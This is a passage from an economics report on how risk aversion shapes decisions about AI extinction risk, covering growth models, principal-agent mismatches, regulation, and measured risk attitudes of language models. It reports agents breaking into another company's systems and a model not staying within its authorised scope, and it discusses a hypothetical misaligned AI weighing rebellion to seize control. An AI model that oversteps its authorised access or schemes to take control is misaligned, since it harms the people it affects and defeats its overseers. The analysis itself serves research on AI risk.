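With these numbers, life is worth living at any income, which avoids the absurd values that ordinary CRRA gives to poor people's lives. Córdoba and Ripoll put the value of a statistical life at $26,000 in Zimbabwe (153 times annual income) and $7.4 million in Luxembourg (105 times). The ratio is higher in Zimbabwe, where lives are shorter, because in this model extra survival is worth more to people who have less of it.

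Córdoba and Ripoll cite comparisons between countries and between Americans in which the value of life rises more slowly than income. Hall and Jones's evidence that it rises about twice as fast as income comes mostly from changes over time. Under ordinary CRRA, the two kinds of evidence imply different values of γ, and Córdoba and Ripoll's model fits the comparisons between countries and individuals better. Their model can also explain rising health spending, because people in an ageing population have fewer years left and so value each one more.

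*Risk Aversion and the Value of Life* (Cordoba and Ripoll 2017), the published version, emphasises that the model gives plausible values of life even when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between dates.

A planner with these preferences would take large risks for wealth. If consumption rises k-fold and then stays constant, the cutoff is

p* = 1 − k^(γ−1)

| Risk worth taking (calculated here) | γ = 0.57 | γ = 0.74 | γ = 0.85 |
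|---|---|---|---|
| To double consumption | 26% | 16% | 10% |
| To raise it tenfold | 63% | 45% | 29% |

The values in the last column are close to the ordinary model's results for log utility with v = 6. σ has no effect because consumption is constant after the decision.

These high cutoffs are weak evidence that people should take such risks. Because there is no utility constant to adjust, a single γ has to fit both the value of life today and the benefit of becoming far richer. Córdoba and Ripoll have data on the first but not the second.

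### Gambles over length of life

Separating attitudes to risk from attitudes to time leaves open how people feel about gambles over how long they live. Someone might have to choose between 60 more years of life for certain and a coin toss that gives either 40 or 80. If consumption is constant and the person doesn't discount the future, each year has the same utility, u. The expected utility of the coin toss is half of 40u plus half of 80u, which is 60u, the same as for the certain 60 years.

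This holds for every γ, because γ describes how utility changes with consumption within a year, and consumption doesn't change. The standard model adds up the utility of each year, so it is risk-neutral about the number of years. A person with γ = 10 would pay a great deal to avoid an uncertain income but would be indifferent about this coin toss.

If the person discounts future years at 2 percent a year, the coin toss is only as good as 56 years for certain (calculated here), so they now choose the certain 60 years. They still have no dislike of risk as such. They choose this way because years 61 to 80 are far away and count for less.

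Bommier and Villeneuve (2004), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Risk to Life*, argue that people are averse to risk over the length of their lives, and find that a model that allows for this fits the available data better. They had to change the standard model because no value of γ in it could produce this aversion.

### Aversion to an early catastrophe

A planner for a whole society faces the same kind of gamble, since a catastrophe could come next year or in a thousand years. Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2014), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, argue that a planner may reasonably want to avoid a very early collapse, even if the expected date of collapse stays the same. If S is the sum of yearly utilities until the collapse, their planner values it at

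(1 − e^(−εS))/ε

This curve flattens as S grows, and ε sets how quickly. Bommier and colleagues call the preferences *multiplicative* because e^(−εS) is a product of one factor for each year. ε has no effect on choices between futures that are certain, so it is separate from both the elasticity and the curvature of yearly utility. They prefer this approach to Epstein–Zin preferences, which can lead people to choose options that are worse whatever happens.

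The planner doesn't discount future utility just because it comes later. But if yearly utility is a constant u, the formula for a society that lasts T years becomes (1 − e^(−εuT))/ε, which has the same form as discounting at a rate of εu. An economist observing an economy with constant consumption and a fixed risk of collapse couldn't distinguish this planner from one who discounts the future at that rate.

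They differ when the planner can trade consumption for safety. With a yearly hazard of μ, expected welfare is

W = u/(μ + θ)  for a planner who discounts at a rate θ

W = u/(μ + εu)  for the multiplicative planner

Raising u in the second formula also raises the effective discount rate εu, which cancels most of the gain. Extra consumption mainly improves futures in which society already lasts a long time, and the planner cares less about improving those. When εu equals θ, the multiplicative planner will give up (μ + θ)/μ times as much consumption for a small reduction in the hazard. This ratio is about 100 with a discount rate of 1 percent and a hazard of 0.01 percent a year (calculated here).

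Bommier and colleagues apply the idea to climate change. In their model, greenhouse gases raise the probability of an irreversible collapse, after which nothing people did earlier makes any difference. They calibrate both planners to the same economy without climate policy, based on one of Nordhaus's models, and then introduce the risk. The multiplicative planner cuts emissions much faster. Switching to this planner has about the same effect on policy as making the hazard 100 times larger.

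To see how much this could matter for risky technologies, suppose the ordinary hazard is 0.1 percent a year, εu is 2 percent today, and pressing the button raises everyone's consumption tenfold.

| Risk worth taking for a tenfold rise (calculated here) | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard planner | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| Multiplicative planner | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

The multiplicative planner with log utility is more cautious than the standard planner with γ = 3, so anyone who justifies taking a large extinction risk by arguing for a low γ also needs to defend neutrality about when society ends.

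These figures probably overstate the difference. They use the same ū for both planners, but if workers are averse to risk over the length of their lives, the wages they demand for dangerous jobs already reflect that. Fitting the multiplicative model to those wages would require a lower ū, which would raise the model's cutoffs. In these figures, all discounting also comes from risk aversion and none from impatience. The journal version, *Models-as-usual for unusual risks?* (Bommier, Lanz and Zuber, 2015), describes the two sets of preferences as polar cases, and a planner's preferences could fall anywhere between them.

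### Risk aversion over extra years

Jones calculates high cutoffs for an AI that halves mortality on the assumption that extra years of life keep their full value, apart from discounting. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who works on existential risk, relaxes this assumption in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers only the interests of people alive today.

He first assumes no risk aversion. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

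Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, even with an extra year of life or $10,000 added to the prize. To allow for this, he applies the CRRA formula to discounted, quality-adjusted life-years. Here γ measures how quickly extra years lose value, so it isn't comparable with a γ for consumption. He uses 0.26, with a range of 0.15 to 0.35, based on health economists' studies of how people value different lengths of life.

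Someone with a γ of 0.26 would refuse the coin flip but accept up to a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double their remaining life. Many people would find that risk far too high. Someone who would accept at most a 10 percent chance has a γ of about 0.85, so the table also includes that value.

| Risk worth taking, by γ over life-years (calculated here) | 0 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
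| 80 years instead of 40 | 50% | 40% | 36% | 10% |
| 1,400 years instead of 40 | 97% | 93% | 90% | 41% |
| The same, discounted at 3% | 44% | 35% | 32% | 8% |
| Mortality halved, each life worth a third more | 25% | 19% | 17% | 4% |

The last row is the case from Jones's revised model in which people discount their own lives at 1 percent a year. Within Bostrom's range, diminishing returns to life-years reduce the acceptable risk only modestly, and less than discounting at 3 percent does. At 0.85, the risk worth taking to halve mortality is about as low as the risk a planner with γ = 2 for consumption would take for faster growth. Longer life is therefore a strong reason to accept risk only if extra years keep most of their value.

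The surveys behind Bostrom's range ask about ordinary lifespans, so they are weak evidence about the value of a thousandth year. Bostrom thinks people find it plausible that about 70 years is enough for anyone mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. In one study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This suggests that years don't lose their value just because someone has already had many of them.

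Bostrom mainly asks when to launch AI, given that waiting makes it safer. With risk aversion, he recommends launching immediately in fewer cases and waiting longer in others. He still generally finds that long delays are worthwhile only when the initial risk is very high and safety improves at a moderate pace. A constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) function gives broadly similar launch dates.

His calculation averages over ordinary mortality to get expected life-years, and only then applies the curved utility function to the gamble on AI. His planner is therefore averse to the risk of an AI catastrophe but neutral about the risk of people dying while they wait. If the model treated both risks the same way, waiting would look less attractive.

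### Dying alone and dying together

There might be a good reason to treat those deaths differently. An AI catastrophe would kill everyone at once (an aggregate risk), whereas ordinary deaths are mostly independent of each other (an idiosyncratic risk). Growiec and Prettner quote a 2010 paper by Robson and Samuelson, which argues that evolution should make animals "more averse to aggregate risk than to equivalent idiosyncratic risk".

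Suppose, for example, that each animal has an even chance of leaving one or four offspring and then dies. If the chances are independent, a large population multiplies by 2.5 every generation. If the weather gives all the animals the same outcome, the population multiplies by either one or four, and over many generations it typically doubles each time. After ten generations, the population is about 9,500 times its original size if the chances are independent, but typically about 1,000 times if they are shared. Selection in this example favours animals that are risk-neutral about independent gambles but treat shared ones as if they had log utility (all calculations are this report's own).

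The difference is even larger when the risk of total loss is shared. A population can easily replace 1 percent of its members in each generation, but if it has a 1 percent chance of dying out in each generation, its chance of lasting 500 generations is less than 1 percent (calculated here). Growiec and Prettner similarly suggest that people may accept more risk to their own lives than to humanity's, because having children protects against the first risk but not the second.

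They deal with this by assuming that any extra aversion to extinction can be added to the discount rate. That doesn't work well for an immediate risk, because a higher discount rate makes their planner with γ = 2 accept more risk. Giving the loss from extinction extra weight is more direct. If that loss counted double, the cutoff for 10 percent growth in Jones's adoption model would fall from 36 to 22 percent with log utility, and from 4.9 to 2.5 percent with γ = 2 (calculated here).

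Evolution may explain why people fear shared risks more than individual ones, but it doesn't show that a planner should. Someone who faces a 10 percent chance of death loses the same expected years of life whether or not everyone else would die too. A planner that gives extra weight to shared deaths may refuse a gamble that every person alive would accept for themselves. The planner in Jones's running-time model makes the choice that each person would make alone.

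People also have conflicting intuitions about shared risk. Bostrom says in a footnote that his probability of doom could instead represent the expected fraction of people killed. His 97 percent cutoff would then allow a technology that was certain to kill almost 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. Many people would find that even worse than a gamble in which everyone lives or dies together, although each person's chance of survival is the same.

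Much of what seems especially bad about extinction is the loss of things other than present lives, such as future generations and the projects they would have continued. A planner can count those losses directly, which makes extinction worse than the same number of separate deaths without assuming a special aversion to shared risk.

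## When decision-makers are less risk-averse than the public

In the models so far, whoever chooses the risk has the same preferences as the people who bear it. In practice, a company's managers or a political leader may choose for everyone. Economists call the party whose interests are at stake the *principal* and the party who decides on its behalf the *agent*. Here the principal is the public, and the agent is a developer or leader who would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else but may have a different γ.

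### A bold agent and a cautious public

In Jones's running-time model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly hazard of extinction. An agent with γ = 1 runs the AI for 40 years, while a public with γ = 2 wants to stop after 4.5. If the AI runs for T years, the public's expected utility is

e^(−0.01T) · (7 − e^(−0.1T))

The public's expected yearly utility is 6 with no AI, 6.08 at the public's own optimum and 4.68 under the agent's choice (calculated here, like the other figures for this example). Under the agent's choice, people who survive the 40 years are 55 times richer, but this raises their yearly utility only from 6 to 6.98, and there is a one-in-three chance that nobody survives. For the public, this is as bad as a 22 percent chance of extinction with no gain in income, because 0.78 × 6 is also 4.68.

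A mismatch in risk aversion does much less harm when the agent is more cautious than the public. If the public has γ = 1 and the agent has γ = 2, the agent stops after 4.5 years and the public's expected utility is 6.17, which is 8 percent below the 6.70 it would get at its own optimum. The cautious public with the bold agent loses 23 percent. If the agent stops too early, people can lose only what AI would have added to their lives, but if it stops too late, they can lose the lives they already have.

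| Agent's γ | Years of running the AI | Total risk | Expected utility for a public with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% | 4.68 |
| 1.2 | 15.5 | 14% | 5.81 |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 7.8% | 6.04 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.4% | 6.08 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.4% | 6.07 |

An agent's γ can differ from the public's and still leave the public better off than having no AI, as long as it is between about 1.4 and 3. An agent with γ = 3 leaves the public almost as well off as one that shares its γ. But if the agent's γ could be either 1 or 2, the public should delegate the decision only if the probability that γ is 1 is below about 6 percent.

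These losses are smaller if the economy would grow at 2 percent a year even without AI. In that case, with a discount rate of 2 percent, the γ = 1 agent runs the AI for only 10 years. For the γ = 2 public, this is as bad as a 5 percent chance of extinction (calculated here).

### Other reasons to take more risk

An agent can also take more risk than the public wants without having a lower γ. In Jones's model, private gain explains little of this, even though a developer could make far more money from AI than most people will. An agent who starts with average consumption and has γ = 2, like the public, never wants to run the AI for more than about 5.6 years (calculated here), however fast it makes their own consumption grow. Faster growth makes each year of running the AI more attractive, but it also makes the agent rich sooner, which gives them more to lose.

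Real developers and leaders are often rich already, which ought to make them more cautious. With γ = 2 and the same ū, someone who consumes 100 times the average has a yearly utility of 6.99 out of a possible 7. The largest risk they should accept for unlimited consumption is

1 − 6.99/7 = 0.14 percent

compared with 14.3 percent for an average person. They would start Jones's AI only if it multiplied their own consumption about a thousandfold every year (calculated here). Jones expects people with different incomes, or different values of γ, to "feel very differently" about using AI.

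Someone this rich would never switch the AI on, even with log utility (γ = 1). A year of their life would be worth 10.6 years of consumption, and the planner in Jones's example stops when that figure reaches 10. They would start the AI only if their γ were below about 0.98 (10.6 and 0.98 are both calculated here). The agent who runs the AI for 40 years must therefore have fairly ordinary means or want something other than consumption.

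Longer life can tempt even a rich leader, because the risk worth taking for it hardly depends on wealth or γ. Fame and power might also tempt a rich leader, but the models don't include them.

An agent may also believe that the risk is low. Someone with γ = 2 and average consumption would run the AI for 40 years if they thought the hazard was 0.026 percent a year instead of 1 percent (calculated here). An outsider who saw only the 40 years couldn't tell this person from a better-informed agent with γ = 1. The difference matters because better evidence about the danger could change only the first person's mind. Ignorance seems to play a part. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least worried about catastrophe.

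An agent may also take more risk because it doesn't have to pay for all the harm it causes other people. This is clearest for catastrophes that leave survivors. A company worth $100 billion that causes $10 trillion of damage can lose at most 1 percent of that amount. Extinction would kill the agent too, so even a selfish agent in the running-time model stops when the planner would, as long as both have the same γ and the agent's consumption grows as fast as everyone else's.

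Competition can lead agents to take more risk than any of them wants. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis, adds a race to Jones's running-time model. Two teams with log utility each decide how much to use AI, and the one that gets further wins. In the main example, the loser consumes 30 percent less than the winner, and the leading team starts with an advantage equal to 1.8 years of AI use. To win, the leader has to go so far that the other team would rather lose than overtake it.

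The leader uses AI for 139 years instead of 40. Expected utility is 4.9, below the 6 that both teams would have had without AI, and humanity's chance of survival is about 25 percent. (The figure of 0.25 percent in the draft is a slip.) If the leader's advantage were worth at least 3.6 years, the leader could stop at 40 years and still win.

Currie also gives a formula for other values of γ. With γ = 2 and the other numbers unchanged, the leader stops after 12.7 years, at a total risk of 12 percent (calculated here). A lone agent with γ = 1.3 would take about the same risk. So an outsider could easily mistake a more risk-averse agent in a race for a less risk-averse agent without rivals.

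### Reducing what the agent gains

If low γ really is the problem, the public could make the agent's own reward grow more slowly. Suppose the agent has γ = 1 and their consumption grows at a rate h while the AI runs. They stop when a year of life, worth 6 + hT, reaches h/0.01. This gives

T = 100 − 6/h

When the decision-makers' consumption grows at h = 10 percent, they want to stop after T = 40 years. Cutting h to about 6.3 percent lowers T to 4.5 years, the same stopping time that a public with γ = 2 wants. Everyone else's consumption still grows at 10 percent.

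A tax could do this, but it would have to rise the longer the AI ran, from about 15 percent of the agent's consumption after 4.5 years to 31 percent after ten. A flat tax owed whether or not the AI runs would backfire. At 30 percent of consumption, it would lead the agent to run the AI for 43.6 years instead of 40, because a poorer person has less to lose (all figures calculated here).

The public also has to set the tax very precisely. If the agent's consumption grows at 7 percent, they run the AI for 14 years, and at 6 percent they never start. The right tax rate depends on the agent's γ, which the public probably doesn't know. The table shows what happens if the public sets the tax for an agent with γ = 1 but the agent's actual γ is different.

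| Agent's true γ | Running time, own growth 10% | Running time, own growth 6.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | never stops | 59 years |
| 0.9 | never stops | 12 years |
| 1 | 40 years | 4.5 years |
| 1.5 | 8.1 years | 1.1 years |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 0.6 years |

The value the agent places on life matters as much. If they valued a year of life today at 5 years of consumption instead of 6, they would run the AI for 20 years under the same tax (these figures and the table were calculated for this report). The tax would have little effect on an agent who mainly wants fame, power or a longer life.

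### Caps, liability and delay

A cap on running time is more robust because the public doesn't need to know the agent's γ to set it. If the public forbids anyone to run the AI for more than 4.5 years, every agent who wanted to run it longer stops at 4.5 years. The public still needs to know its own γ and the hazard, and it needs a way to check that the agent has stopped.

The cap has to limit total risk. A yearly hazard limit of, for example, 1 percent would have no effect on the γ = 1 agent, who could stay at the limit for 40 years. The AI Futures Project's suggested cap of 1 percent a month has the same weakness unless something else limits how long a company can stay at that level.

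Deciding whether to delay requires even less information about the agent. In Jones's model, nobody with average consumption and a γ between 1 and 3 wants to start the AI while the hazard is above 1.67 percent a year. A cautious public and a bold agent can therefore agree to wait until the hazard falls below that level. After that, they disagree again about how long to run the AI.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, favor delay for another reason, because people learn about the danger while they wait. Everyone in their model is risk-neutral, so any disagreement comes from damage that firms don't pay for, not from γ. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be disastrous, and a sector that has switched may be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a disaster less likely,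 so it is best for sectors to switch gradually, with the most dangerous last.

In their example, the chance of disaster starts at 20 percent, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for the old one, the last sector should switch after about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8 percent a year, the last sector should wait almost 60 years. The wait is longer when the technology improves faster because the damage grows with the technology's power, and because the later benefits are so large that a short delay hardly reduces their total value.

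Firms move sooner because they bear only part of the damage. In one version of the example, a firm whose sector would do damage worth five times its output bears only about 2.2 times its output. The last firms then switch after roughly 30 and 40 years, instead of 43 and 59 (calculated here from the model's formulas). Acemoglu and Lensman show that the government can correct this with a yearly tax on firms that use the new technology:

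tax = μλη · (D − d) · Q/(ρ − g)

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which such a disaster would occur, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. D is the damage to society and d is the part the firm bears, both as multiples of the sector's output, Q. Dividing by ρ − g, the discount rate minus the technology's growth rate, adds up the damage over all later years. With growth of 2.6 percent, the tax starts at 21 percent of output in a sector where D is 2 and at 99 percent where D is 5 (calculated here).

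Setting a separate tax for each sector takes a lot of information. A single tax for the whole economy is easier, but it can't change the order in which sectors adopt the technology, and the most dangerous sector may be one where firms bear little of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman cite AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. They suggest a *regulatory sandbox*, in which safer sectors can use the technology freely and the government bans it in the others until a set date. Some version of this always improves on having no regulation. The published version (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) adds that any chance of very large damage makes the best delay longer, even when the expected damage is small.

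A tax of this kind makes firms pay for harm they would otherwise ignore, but an agent with a low γ already takes that harm into account. The agent in Jones's example faces the whole risk of death and still runs the AI for 40 years. To correct for a low γ, the government would have to charge more than the expected damage, by an amount that again depends on the agent's γ.

Liability, which makes a company pay for harm after it has happened, has a similar problem. Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that liability works better than restrictions imposed in advance in many scenarios. That is a good reason to use it for harms that leave a victim to sue and a company able to pay, but an extinction would leave neither. Liability also deters people with a lower γ less, because they will give up less to avoid a large financial loss.

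### How risk-averse are the people who decide?

There is little evidence that the people in charge of AI have an unusually low γ. In his slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) asks, "Maybe entrepreneurs are not very risk averse?" beside the 33 percent risk for log utility, but he offers no data.

Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to make the decision. Judging from these people's careers and public appearances, they think this group has "exceptionally low aversion to existential risk". Humanity as a whole could then act as if it were much less risk-averse than the average person, or even as if it liked risk. Growiec and Prettner also point out that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the risk of doom at about 10 to 25 percent but continue to build AI.

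If faster growth were the only reason to go ahead, those figures would imply upper limits on γ. In Jones's adoption model, a person with average consumption who accepts a 10 percent risk for 10 percent growth has a γ of at most about 1.5, and one who accepts a 25 percent risk has a γ of at most about 1.1. For someone who consumes 100 times the average, the limits are about 1.14 and 1.0 (all calculated here). These values are low, but not far from Chetty's central estimate of 1 for ordinary workers. Taken at face value, they suggest that the leaders are unusual mainly in accepting so much risk despite being so rich.

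But they probably shouldn't be taken at face value. A leader may think that rivals will build the AI anyway. If the risk would be 25 percent without their company and 20 percent with it, going ahead reduces the risk, so even a very cautious person would do it. Growiec and Prettner themselves say that competition between companies or countries may make leaders feel forced into the gamble.

The lower estimates of γ that Elminejad and colleagues found among stockholders and wealthy households are indirect evidence that decision-makers are less risk-averse than the public, but we can't infer much from them about a few particular executives. Founders often keep most of their wealth in one company, but they may do so out of confidence rather than tolerance for risk.

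In 2026, AI companies paused or shelved some of their work, which is hard to reconcile with Growiec and Prettner's description of AI development as "unabated". In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic said in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a model that didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

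The pauses show that these companies respond to danger, but we can infer little from them about anyone's γ. In Jones's model, anyone with average consumption and a γ of at least 0.8 stops on learning that the hazard is 2 percent a year instead of 1, so the pauses are evidence against the idea that the leaders like risk. That evidence is weak, because a pause of a few weeks sacrifices very little if it makes the AI safer, and the companies were also under outside pressure.

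Surveys of the public usually ask only how likely people think a catastrophe is. To learn how much risk people would accept, researchers also need to ask whether they would go ahead at the risk they name. Someone who puts the risk at 15 percent and would not accept it in return for 10 percent growth has a γ of at least about 1.3, if v is 6 (calculated here). Without answers to both questions from both the public and leaders, nobody can say how much the two groups differ in risk aversion.

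### Sharing the gains but not the risk

If the danger were only financial, differences in γ between people would be useful. Robert Wilson showed in *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968) how a group should divide a gamble over money. Each person should bear a share of any small risk in proportion to their *risk tolerance*, which under CRRA is their consumption divided by their γ. The group then behaves like a single person whose risk tolerance is the sum of everyone's.

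Suppose two people each consume $50,000, one with γ = 1 and the other with γ = 2. Their risk tolerances are $50,000 and $25,000, so the less risk-averse person should bear two-thirds of any small loss. Their combined consumption is $100,000 and their combined tolerance is $75,000, so the group's γ is 1.33. As they get richer, the less risk-averse person should also receive more of the gains. If their total consumption rises tenfold and they share it efficiently, that person consumes 16 times their original amount and the other consumes 4 times theirs. The group's γ is then 1.11 (calculated here).

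The bold person can't take on two-thirds of the extinction risk and leave the cautious one with a third, because either both live or both die. A planner therefore has to weigh their interests against each other. If half the population had γ = 1 and half had γ = 2, a planner who added up their utilities would run Jones's AI for about 10 years, at a total risk of 10 percent. The cautious half would be almost exactly as well off as with no AI (calculated here).

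People who differ in risk aversion can still agree to take a risk if they share the gains. Suppose a technology carries a 10 percent risk of extinction but would otherwise make two people with equal consumption 2.5 times richer. With v at 6, the person with γ = 1 accepts, since they need only about 1.95 times their present consumption to make up for the risk. The person with γ = 2 needs 3 times, so they refuse. If the first person promises to transfer enough to give the second slightly more than 3 times their present consumption, the first still has almost twice their own, and both are better off going ahead (calculated here).

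No payment is large enough to persuade someone with γ = 2 to accept a risk above 14.3 percent, or someone with γ = 3 to accept one above 7.7 percent. The agent who runs Jones's AI for 40 years imposes a 33 percent risk, so they couldn't buy either person's consent, even by giving away everything the AI produced.

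## When the agent is an AI with its own risk aversion

The agents in the previous section were people, who would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else. An AI that makes decisions for people may have no such stake, and its risk aversion depends on how its developers train it. If it tries to maximise expected consumption, its γ is 0 and it is risk-neutral.

A risk-neutral AI would accept extinction risks that the public would refuse. If it treats death only as zero consumption, it accepts up to a 50 percent chance of extinction to double everyone's consumption, and up to 90 percent to raise it tenfold. A public with γ = 2 and v, the value of a year of life, at 6 accepts only 7.7 and 13 percent. Giving the AI the same v lowers its limits to 14 and 60 percent (calculated here), which are still above the public's. In Jones's running-time model, the AI would never switch the technology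 off.

### Should an AI copy its user?

The obvious remedy is to give the AI the same attitude to risk as its user. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares two designs. A *proxy agent* copies its user's risk attitude, whereas an *off-the-shelf tool* has an attitude that its developers set or tightly limit.

In their example, Nate and Kate both much prefer a fashionable restaurant to a mediocre one, but have only a 50 percent chance of getting a table at the fashionable one. Nate takes the chance and Kate books the mediocre restaurant. An AI that knew only their tastes and the odds couldn't book correctly for both. Here a proxy agent seems clearly better, since nobody else is affected.

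Clatterbuck and colleagues also look at human professionals. A personal assistant and a client can agree on how the assistant should act, but lawyers have to follow the standards of their profession. The right arrangement depends on the stakes, on whether people enter it voluntarily, and on how it affects outsiders. An AI that copied a reckless user could endanger everyone, and there might be nobody to hold responsible. That is a strong reason not to use proxy agents for decisions about catastrophic risk, where one user's γ would determine what happens to everyone.

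Copying a user's risk attitudes is also hard. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that people's answers to hypothetical questions don't predict their actual choices, and that different ways of measuring risk attitudes disagree. Sometimes no value of γ fits a person's choices. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference implies that 0.11 times the utility of $1 million is more than 0.10 times the utility of $5 million, and the second implies the reverse. No utility function allows both, so a CRRA proxy for someone with both preferences would get one of these choices wrong.

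Users could instead set the AI's risk aversion themselves. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model with adjustable risk aversion, although the risk they studied is that the model writes something harmful.

### An agent that can't lose more than it has

Even an AI with exactly the right goals may take the wrong risks if it bears no losses after its task ends. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI assistant whose user has limited patience. Good answers increase the user's patience and bad ones reduce it. When none is left, the user ends the conversation, and nothing that happens afterwards matters to the AI.

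Suppose the user has 10 units of patience left and there is time for one more answer. The AI can lose at most those 10 units, but the user suffers the whole loss.

| Answer | Possible results | Average for the user | Average for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | always +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% +10, 10% −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 95% +10, 5% −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

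The user would be best off with the moderate answer, but the AI gives the very detailed one. With one answer left, it does this whenever the user has less than 50 units of patience (calculated here).

The same AI becomes too cautious when many answers remain in the conversation. Each later answer is worth about 7, so with 1,000 answers left, a 5 percent chance of ending the conversation means an expected loss of about 350. Asking for detail eleven times in a row, until the user is patient enough to continue after a bad moderate answer, loses only about 66 (both figures calculated here). An observer could think this AI is risk-seeking or risk-averse, although its instructions are risk-neutral throughout.

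Fining the AI for the worst result doesn't help. If the −100 became −1,000, the average for the AI would still be 9, because it never loses more than 10. Rewarding a safe alternative does help. In this example, asking for detail would have to earn more than 9 instead of 1 (calculated here). Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that rewards can always rule out a bad result if some safer action has no outcomes in common with the dangerous one, but they can't guarantee it otherwise. Making the AI plan further ahead also helps. All of this assumes that the AI plans perfectly and knows the odds, so it may not describe a real agent.

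### Measured risk aversion in language models

Several groups have tested current language models. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments that differed in average return and risk. The models had to answer without reasoning first. All twelve were risk-averse, though how much depended on which company had made them.

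The models' rankings were fairly consistent. But moving an investment to another place on the list, or adding a third investment that was worse in every way, could change how much a model valued it. These shifts matter mainly when two options are nearly equal. Buchanan and Foster fitted a quadratic utility function, so their estimates can't be read as values of γ.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, found newer models to be close to risk-neutral. In their test of stability, a model chooses between a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens in a game and a guaranteed amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They repeated each question 50 times to find the *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed amount the model values as much as the gamble. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. They count 9.49 as perfectly risk-neutral,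 presumably because the switching point is about 9.5 for a model that prefers the gamble to 9 tokens but takes a guaranteed 10.

The newer models are also more stable. Rewording the question or reordering the options made almost no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than these, and its certainty equivalent moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the guaranteed amounts together or one at a time. The paper's figures measure spread, so they show that Claude Opus 5 was the least stable of the four, although the text calls it the most stable. A later model, Claude Opus 5.5, often refused to choose.

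Mikaelson and colleagues think that newer models have steadier attitudes to risk because they calculate the expected value. GPT-5.6 Sol did this with little regard for what was at stake, even when a scenario involved legal limits. A steady attitude is easier to predict, but this one is risk neutrality (γ = 0), which serves a cautious public worst.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A model that has to answer immediately can't calculate much, and a question about investments may lead it to echo the cautious advice people usually give about them. Mikaelson and colleagues included some scenarios with real consequences but used only even odds. They warn that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict what it does when it acts on its own.

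It is also hard to turn these answers into a γ. GPT-4.1's answer implies a γ of 0.2 to 0.3 if the tokens are counted as its only wealth, but 4 to 6 if it behaves as though it already has 100 tokens (both calculated here). Nobody knows how much wealth to assume for a language model, or whether it makes sense to assume any.

### Paying an AI not to rebel

An AI may also have goals of its own. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) imagine an AI that has ended up wanting to make paperclips and thinks a rebellion would have a 50 percent chance of giving it control of the universe. If it has nothing to lose, it has little reason not to try. They propose paying it to cooperate and letting it spend the money as it likes, subject to some checks, so that it would have something to lose by rebelling.

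This is hopeless if the AI is risk-neutral about resources. Suppose it sees a 51 percent chance that people will keep their promise to pay. They would have to promise it 98 percent of what it could win by rebelling (calculated here). Thornley and MacAskill therefore want companies to train AIs to be risk-averse about resources. They recommend constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), under which attitudes depend on the sum of money at stake and not on how rich the AI is. The utility of having w dollars is

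u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where α, the coefficient of absolute risk aversion, sets how quickly extra dollars lose their value. Utility can never exceed 1, however much the AI owns.

If the AI gets nothing when its rebellion fails or when people break their promise, rebelling has an expected utility of at most 0.5. Cooperating for a payment of x has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−αx)). The AI therefore cooperates if

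x > (1/α) · log(0.51/0.01) = 3.93/α

With α at 0.01, that is about $394 in total, or 10 cents a day if the AI discounts later payments at 10 percent a year. With α at 0.000001, it is about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. Thornley and MacAskill think even the larger sum could be worth paying, since a day's work by a superintelligent AI would be worth far more.

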